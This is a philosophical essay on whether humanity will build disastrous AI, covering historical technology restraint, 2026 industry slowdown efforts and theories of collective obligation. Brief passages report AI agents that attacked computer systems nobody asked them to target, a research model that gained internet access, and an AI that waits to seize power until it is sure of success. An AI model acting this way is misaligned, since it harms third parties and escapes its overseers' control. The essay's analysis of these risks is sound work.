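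Restraint is also more likely to fail the longer it has to last. If worldwide restraint on some technology has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, the chance that it lasts from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 is 0.99⁷⁴, or about 48%. At 5% a year, the chance is about 2%.

### The trade-off between "can" and "will"

Raising the ceiling on effort makes Dung's first premise easier to accept and his second harder, which can mislead a reader who compares two ceilings. Suppose the reader first sets the ceiling at 1% of world output a year. She thinks there is a 50% chance that such an effort would produce the AI by 2100, and a 95% chance that key actors will make the effort and let the work continue. The probability that somebody builds the AI is then at least 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%.

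She then considers an effort of 10% of world output, as in a major war. She gives an 80% chance that this effort would succeed, but only a 20% chance that key actors will make it. Multiplying the two gives a 16% chance that the effort is made and succeeds.

Both results are lower bounds on the same probability, so they don't conflict. The 16% covers only futures in which key actors spend 10% of world output, and leaves out those in which they spend 1% and succeed. The probability is therefore at least 47.5%, and the calculation that assumes the larger effort doesn't raise this bound. Multiplying the 80% from one calculation by the 95% from the other, to get 76%, would be a mistake. It is an easy one to make, because people say "humanity can build it" whichever level of spending they assume.

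Resistance involves a similar trade-off. If the first premise assumes that nobody resists, the probability of the second has to account for every possible ban. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that an effective ban will last until 2100 can't give the second premise a probability above 70%, however strong the incentives are.

### Nuclear weapons, survival and warnings

Dung considers three objections to his second premise. The first is that countries sometimes agree to restrain a dangerous technology, as they have with nuclear weapons. He replies that the United States used nuclear weapons in war, that other countries later came close to using them, and that more countries have acquired them despite the treaties. He also thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, because only an actor with the resources of a state can build a nuclear weapon, and building one requires large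 facilities that others can watch. In addition, few companies profit from nuclear weapons, and nobody doubts that they are dangerous.

The second premise says only that someone will build the technology, so the record on use is mostly irrelevant. The history of building supports Dung, because the Americans built the bomb within a few years of deciding to try. But few countries followed, and that is better evidence for his critics than the record on use. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine had them when Dung wrote. Treaties, alliances and threats can apparently keep the number of builders small when building requires large, visible plants. The most advanced AI also requires large, visible data centres at present, so Dung's contrast is less convincing for the first dangerous system than for the cheaper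 copies that might follow.

Another objection is that nobody wants to be disempowered or killed, so nobody has a reason to build AI that would do it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one". They reply that this works only if people can recognise such an AI before they build it and then cooperate to stop everyone else from building it. Dung similarly answers that the danger is neither obvious nor certain, and that reasonable people will disagree about particular systems.

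In 2026, even people who take the danger seriously disagree in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks this would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, Amodei could build something disastrous while sincerely trying to avoid it. A shared interest in survival would keep the technology from being built only if even the most optimistic developers believed that building it would lead to disaster.

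The last objection is that a failed takeover by a less capable AI might frighten people into stopping. Dung accepts that this could happen. But such a warning would not remove the incentives or reduce the number of actors, and it might never come, because AI systems could improve too suddenly or a system could wait until it was confident of succeeding.

A modest test of this came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei gave the attacks as one of two reasons why he now wanted to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. So early warnings can change the minds of people who run AI companies. But Amodei asked for slower progress, not an end to it. Nobody died in the attacks, and a deadly incident might have a much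 larger effect.

### Technologies that people have held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, lists technologies that people have held back despite their apparent value, including geoengineering, some genetic engineering and several kinds of medical research. In one of her cases, from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against a type of streptococcus that killed about half a million people a year. Matthijs Maas collects further cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022) and argues that restraint has been more common than people assume. Restraint is easy to overlook because few people think about the technologies that nobody built.

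These cases refute the idea that people always build whatever would be useful. Dung's premise is harder to refute, because it requires only one builder by a distant date. One country's rules delayed the streptococcus vaccine by about thirty years, after which trials could resume. Sweden worked towards a nuclear weapon after the Second World War and gave it up, but other countries had already built theirs. Most European countries grow almost no genetically modified crops, while farmers in the United States and Brazil grow them on a vast scale.

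Human cloning is a better case for Dung's critics. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so cloning a person is probably possible. Thirty years after Dolly, no one is confirmed to have done it. Many countries forbid it, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called on all countries to do so in a nonbinding declaration. But there has also been little to gain. Few people want a clone, and infertile couples have other ways to have children. Attempts with animals often fail, so a scientist who tried to clone a person would risk a dead or disabled child and the end of their own career.

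Editing the genes of embryos that will become children offers more, including protection against inherited disease. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited it. Yet in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. People often cite embryo editing as a success for restraint, and it is one if the aim was to keep the practice from becoming common. It is a failure by the standard of Dung's second premise, because somebody did it.

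He Jiankui needed only a small team and a fertility clinic to create gene-edited babies. An individual could not build the most advanced AI in 2026 with so few resources, which makes AI easier to hold back for now, but the profits from AI make holding it back much harder. It is difficult to find a technology that promised its builders very large profits or military power and that nobody built for several decades after it became possible. Past cases therefore give some reason to expect delays and refusals by some countries, but little reason to expect that everyone will refrain until 2100.

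### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined, and they saw no good reason to expect the laboratories to act responsibly when the stakes were higher. By late 2026 several laboratories had done slightly more than that conclusion would suggest.

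Amodei's position changed greatly. In January he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". In September he argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful. On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI could improve itself. It would also let the government block a model whose abilities had advanced beyond its safety measures. He still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

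Anthropic also took some steps of its own. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland reports what the AI Futures Project's model implies about each measure:

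| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Delaying one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities, which is probably slightly too low |
| Waiting 14 days with every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days with every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones |

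Delaying one run has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. These estimates come from one uncertain model, but even a tenfold error would make little difference to a deadline of 2100, though it would matter a great deal to someone who expected dangerous AI in 2027 and wanted a few more months to prepare.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious sacrifice, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

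Not all of this is prevention effort in Dung's sense, either, because work that makes AI safe enough to build can be valuable and still bring that AI closer. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than a hundred others, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). But Amodei hopes that careful companies will lead the field and that rivals will copy them. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that this "race to the top" still encourages everyone to race to superintelligence.

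OpenAI's pauses were shorter but stopped more of its work. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and then resumed with stricter controls. A pause that ends when the company has fixed a fault is more like a safety stoppage at a factory than a decision not to build.

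Companies that want to slow down together also risk breaking competition law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Competition law exists to stop companies from agreeing to produce less, but in an assurance problem such an agreement would let them hold back. Amodei has asked the American government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety. Diario TI reports that he also thinks self-regulation is not enough, because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public. This is the problem of the single builder again, and only governments can penalise a company that refuses.

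The strongest proposal before the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, along with systems that show certain warning traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress had not passed it by early December. If it became law and were enforced well, it would test Dung's premise, at least in the United States.

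The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, is much weaker. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They include France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

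Many people in the AI industry would welcome more restraint. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of America's leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay. But Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The White House and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might help them trust each other but doesn't restrain either side.

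Efforts at prevention are therefore much greater in 2026 than in 2023, but still far too small to keep anyone from building what Dung describes. Nearly all of them aim to make AI arrive later or more safely. Together with the record of other technologies, this is a good reason to give his second premise a high probability, perhaps 85% or 90% if the first premise assumes no more effort than companies already make. The main reason not to go higher is that opinions have changed quickly. Amodei went from calling a slowdown untenable to asking for one in about eight months, after an incident in which nobody was hurt. A worse incident in the remaining 74 years could persuade governments to stop the work altogether.

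## Judging who ought to act on what humanity can do

A reader who expects someone to build dangerous AI may reason that humanity can refrain from building it, so humanity ought to refrain, so she ought to do her part. Campaigners argue the same way for building things, such as fusion plants. Neither step follows without further premises. The step from "can" to "ought" fails because humanity can also make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody thinks it ought to. The step from humanity to the individual fails in Lawford-Smith's example of a broken-down car that only three people together can move. It would be good if you and your two friends pushed it, but they dislike the driver and have gone to sit further down the road. You have no duty to push the car alone, because it wouldn't move.

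### "Ought" implies "can"

Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has an obligation to do what they cannot do. Showing that humanity can do something therefore removes one excuse for not doing it, but doesn't show that it is worth doing.

The "can" in this principle means more than physical possibility. In *What 'We'?*, Lawford-Smith imagines a student whose flatmate locks her in the bathroom on the day of a protest. It would be no use telling her that the laws of nature allow her to be there. Wringe adds that being locked in doesn't excuse her if the door is so flimsy that she could easily knock it down.

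If humanity has an obligation, the principle seems to require that humanity, and not just each person, can fulfil it. Lawford-Smith thinks this defeats the claim that humanity has an obligation, because it makes little sense to ask whether an unorganised group would succeed if it tried. Wringe replies that people already make excuses about what they could have done together. For example, people blamed for staying away from a protest that failed to make the news may answer that it would have been too small even if they had all come. Their excuse makes sense even though they were never organised.

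Wringe seems to be right about this, but on this reading "ought implies can" excludes very little. Wringe says that the German soldiers may have been able to stop Hitler, in the sense that they would have stopped him if each had tried in the right way. In the same sense, humanity can refrain from building any technology. The more important question is whether only agents can have obligations, a view that Wringe calls the "Agency Principle" and has opposed since *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010). In the later article, Wringe claims to have shown only that "ought implies can" gives no reason to deny that humanity has obligations.

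### Abilities without obligations

Collins thinks that humanity has abilities but no obligations. She argues that only something that can make decisions can have an obligation, and that a group such as humanity can't make decisions. To defend the second claim, she considers three ways humanity might seem to make a decision.

Somebody might announce that humanity will halt climate change, and others might join one by one until everybody had decided to help. Collins still sees only billions of personal decisions. Nobody has adopted a rule that lets a majority decide for the rest, and a group with such a rule would already be on its way to becoming an agent. Saying "humanity decided" also explains no more than saying that each person did. Most importantly, each person keeps the final say over her own decision.

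Debate doesn't change this. The members of an internet forum might argue until they all aim to halt climate change, and some might put heavy pressure on others. Collins accepts that members may be accountable for their influence but denies that the forum has decided anything. A member who promises to do whatever the others do is following their many separate decisions rather than a decision by the forum.

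Conditional commitments are harder to dismiss. The philosopher David Velleman describes two people deciding whether to take a walk. One says "I'll go for a walk if you will", and the other answers "Then I will". Neither statement settles anything alone, but together they settle what both people will do. Anthropic's pledge to slow down if every rival did the same was one half of such an exchange. Collins objects that people's choices can jointly cause an action without being a group decision. For example, a driver might decide to turn left if the car ahead does. If it does, both drivers' decisions cause her to turn, but the driver ahead doesn't know about her plan. Velleman excludes this case by requiring that the statements be public and that one answer the other. Collins replies that the walkers' exchange is still only a series of events that leads each of them to decide.

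The two walkers have clearly settled something together, so in their case this looks like a dispute about the word "decision". But eight billion people can't exchange promises this way, so Collins's conclusion about humanity holds even if she is wrong about the walkers.

Collins links obligations to decisions because we make demands of adults, companies and states, and feel wronged if they ignore us, but we make no demands of infants or volcanoes. She rejects the reply that things that can't decide have obligations and merely have an excuse for not fulfilling them, because those with an excuse still owe something. A man who misses a meeting because his train broke down owes an apology, whereas a volcano owes nobody anything. She also thinks that the function of obligations is to guide action, partly by letting other people make demands of us or advise us. Demands and advice leave the decision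 to whoever receives them, so they have no point if the recipient can't decide.

Some philosophers try to avoid this argument by saying that the members of a group hold an obligation jointly, since each member can make decisions. Collins asks us to imagine God or aliens ordering everyone, through a giant loudspeaker, to halt climate change. Each listener would naturally feel that God or the aliens had overestimated her powers, and she could not tell from the order what she should do. Collins allows that joint obligations may be more plausible when there are only two people.

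### Obligations without a group decision

Pinkert holds that people can have a joint obligation whenever they are jointly able to fulfil it. His definition of joint ability requires people to have beliefs about their own parts. Wringe reports that Pinkert thinks people meet this condition for many global problems, although humanity might seem to lack such beliefs. Schwenkenbecher's view is closer to Collins's. She defends joint obligations in simple cases of cooperation, but thinks that ordinary citizens' obligations to tackle problems like poverty are often collective "only in a very weak sense", in that the shared task determines what each person ought to do.

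Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, questions whether duties depend on decisions. In one example, a destitute woman called Fara finds a stranger's wallet. It never occurs to her to keep it, and she makes sure that the owner gets it back. She has fulfilled her duty not to take it, though she never decided not to. Björnsson was answering an earlier version of Collins's argument. The example is a weaker objection to the current version, because Fara could have made a decision if she had felt tempted.

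Björnsson's point about strangers on a beach is a bigger problem for Collins. The strangers have no procedure for deciding whether to rescue a drowning swimmer, but they can get one as soon as somebody suggests a plan and the others agree. Some parliaments take years to reach a decision and still count as able to make one, so it is hard to see why the strangers, who are much quicker, should not count as able too. The comparison is less useful for humanity, because nobody knows how to get eight billion people to agree on a procedure.

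On Björnsson's own definition, which doesn't mention decisions, a group has an obligation to do something if doing it is morally important and the members would ensure it, in a normal way, by caring as much as morality can demand of them. This definition works particularly well for obligations to refrain. In one example, a small ferry would capsize if many of its passengers moved sideways at the same moment. Nearly all of them are sitting quietly, so none of them needs to organise anything, yet they plausibly have an obligation not to capsize it.

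Most people are in a similar position with dangerous AI, since they do their part in not building it by carrying on as they are. The developers, however, are doing work that could produce it. Caring, in Björnsson's sense, includes looking out for dangers, but careful people can still misjudge them. If a developer who cared enough might still build the AI by honest mistake, caring would not ensure restraint, and it would be doubtful whether humanity had an obligation to refrain under this definition.

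Björnsson derives the group's obligation from demands on individuals, and *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents* (Björnsson 2019) argues that the most promising accounts all do something like this. This leaves little difference from Collins, who thinks each agent has an obligation that derives from the problems humanity could solve. They differ more about cases where one person does nothing wrong and the group still fails. Suppose you, Kim and Jo could save a swimmer only together, but Kim and Jo would refuse whatever you did. Björnsson thinks the three of you had an obligation to save the swimmer, though you yourself had no duty even to signal that you were willing. *What Can We Do?* (Wringe 2025) argues that people can appropriately feel collective regret about a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, provided they could have formed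 an agent that would have prevented it.

Lawford-Smith denies that unorganised groups have either abilities or obligations. She imagines a hundred people who drop litter into a very small lake on a hundred consecutive days, until the pollution kills the fish. Each has good reason to think that nobody else is littering. She argues that the hundred could be responsible as a group for killing the fish only if they had an obligation as a group not to do it, and there was no group agent to have that obligation. Each person is responsible only for littering, and those individual responsibilities don't add up to responsibility for the death of the fish.

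She accepts that, on her view, we can lament the suffering when unorganised people fail to prevent a disaster, but we can't call it "avoidable", because nobody had control over the outcome. This seems hard to accept, since the hundred could have avoided killing the fish by taking their litter home. If we separate abilities from obligations, as Collins does for humanity, we can say that they could have avoided it without adding that they had an obligation as a group.

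### The surgeons who went golfing

Stemplowska discusses Estlund's case of two surgeons, Slice and Patch. A patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch then stitches the wound. Surgery without stitching would make the death agonising, but without surgery it would be painless. Each surgeon is going golfing, whatever the other does. Slice ought not to cut, because Patch won't be there to stitch, and Patch has no reason to turn up, because there will be no wound. So each might as well play golf, even though the patient will die needlessly.

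Estlund points out that three claims about the case are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. It is morally wrong if the patient is left to die.
2. If something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently.
3. No agent in this case had an obligation to act differently.

Stemplowska gives up the claim that the death involves a moral wrong. She assumes that the surgeons can't communicate and that each has good reason to expect the other to stay away. (If Slice could bring Patch to the hospital, she thinks Slice ought not to go golfing.) Under these conditions neither can know what would save the patient, so on her account saving the patient isn't feasible, and neither surgeon has left anyone to die. We can still condemn their attitudes, for instance if they feel no regret.

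Her answer suits two surgeons who would each have come if they had known the other was coming. But Estlund's surgeons would play golf anyway, so in their case it seems better to say that some agent had an obligation to act differently. Aas holds that when a group has an obligation, each member must at least be ready to do her part if the others will do theirs. Neither surgeon is ready, so each has failed in a duty, even though neither ought to have started operating alone. Estlund objects that if each surgeon's duty is to act if the other does, neither breaks it, because neither acts. A duty to be ready avoids this objection, since it applies whatever the other surgeon does.

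One could also keep the other two claims and say that the pair violated an obligation even though it is not an agent. Björnsson's definition suggests this view, because two surgeons who cared enough about the patient would presumably have operated.

Two AI developers who each carry on because the other will are in much the same position as the surgeons. Perhaps neither can achieve anything by stopping alone, but it matters whether each would really stop if the other did.

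### Four ways of sharing a task

In 2012, Lawford-Smith worked out what an organised group's obligation requires of its members. In her example, four removal men drop a piano and trap a child under it. Their company ought to lift the piano, but what each man ought to do depends on how their efforts combine.

| Pattern | The piano | Each man ought to do his share |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit helps | Each man who pushes makes the child suffer a little less | Whatever the others do |
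| It takes everyone | Only all four together can lift it | Unless he reasonably believes that another man won't |
| Threshold | The company has eight men, and any four can lift it | Unless he reasonably believes that enough others will |
| Threshold that people can overshoot | Any four of the eight can lift it, but more would get in the way | Unless he reasonably believes that so many others will that he would only do harm |

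A man's share depends on his strength, and it includes trying to persuade the others. His belief about what the others will do has to fit the evidence. If Tom, Mark and Jonno are already bending down and waiting, Kewa can't excuse himself by refusing to believe that they will lift. But if he has good reason to think that they will run away, he has met his obligation without lifting anything. All four men could have such evidence about one another, and then the company would be to blame for failing to lift the piano even though no member was. Lawford-Smith accepts this strange result because the alternative is to require Kewa to push at the piano alone.

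Aas, drawing on the philosopher Robert Goodin, worries that people who don't care could excuse one another too easily. Lawford-Smith's rule can also be too demanding when nobody knows what the others will do. Aas imagines bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula who could kill him only together, but can't discuss it because they are under surveillance. No guard can be confident that the others would join an attempt, or that they wouldn't. Under the rule, each guard would have to act, since he can't reasonably believe that the others won't join. Aas thinks that is too much to ask when a failed attempt would have horrible consequences. But a guard who would hang back even if he became sure that the others would join has failed in his obligation.

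These rules apply to organised groups. Unorganised people can face the same four patterns, but Lawford-Smith thinks their duties come from the good they could do together, since they have no group obligation to divide among themselves.

### A fusion plant and a dangerous AI

If the three firms' fusion plant is well worth building, the magnet maker ought to do its share unless it reasonably believes that one of the others won't, since the plant takes all three. It also ought to try to persuade the others to do theirs. Funding the plant may work differently. If the firms need a fixed sum that any ten of thirty governments could provide, an eleventh need not pay once ten have done so, except perhaps to reduce what the others pay. Basic research is more like easing the child's suffering, because each useful experiment improves the chance of success a little. A well-meaning extra project can also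 do harm. If the world has only enough magnet specialists for two such projects, a third that hired some of them could leave all three unfinished.

If any one developer could build a dangerous AI alone, it will go unbuilt only if every developer refrains. Lawford-Smith gives the example of a supermarket that will stop using plastic bags only if no customer complains. Her rule about reasonable beliefs is very lenient in such cases, because a developer who reasonably believes that one rival will build the AI no longer has to hold back as its share of a joint effort. In January 2026, Amodei said that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and a developer could use that claim to excuse itself in this way.

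The excuse is weaker than it looks because developers seldom know that a rival will succeed. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of building the AI, one withdrawal cuts the chance that somebody builds it from 41% to 34%. Each further withdrawal lowers it again, so a developer has reason to withdraw even if the others don't. Withdrawing fails to lower the chance only if somebody else is certain to build the AI. Even then, a developer's share includes trying to persuade its rivals to stop, and on Aas's view it must be ready to stop if they will. A company that promised to stop if everyone did, while lobbying against any agreement that would make them stop, would meet neither requirement.

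A chip supplier that every developer depends on cannot claim that its refusal would be futile, because its refusal would prevent the AI whatever the others did. If any two of five governments could shut chips down by refusing to sign their licences, a government that expected one other to refuse could not claim that its own refusal would be futile either.

### Helping to form a group that can act

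Most people don't run a company or a government, and they may not belong to any group that could build or prevent the technology. Held argued that strangers can be to blame for failing to form a group when only a group could help. Lawford-Smith applies this to four people passing on the stairs after the removal men have run away. They have no group obligation to lift the piano, because they are not yet a group, but each can see that the child needs help and that they will have to work together.

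Nobody can form a group alone either, so a duty to form one might seem to depend on other people in the same way as a duty to lift. Collins suggested in 2013 that each person has a duty only to take steps towards forming a group, and Lawford-Smith develops this idea. A person can take these steps alone, by saying that she will help if others do, urging them to join, or responding when somebody else starts. Often she only has to nod or add her name to an online list. Signing the AI company employees' open letter to the government was a step of this kind, since it didn't require anyone to stop work alone.

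These duties have limits. In a state full of informants, a person who signals her willingness may be shot for it. Even willing people may disagree about who should lead, or each may hope that somebody else will take the most dangerous part. Lawford-Smith admits that duties to organise can't guarantee that anyone will act, and expects them to work better where people already have rules, roles and ways of choosing leaders. Governments have these, which makes a treaty between a few of them a more realistic aim than an organisation of all humanity. A person's share depends on what she can do, so a minister who could negotiate such a treaty has to do far more than a voter, who may have to do little more than tell the minister that she would support it.
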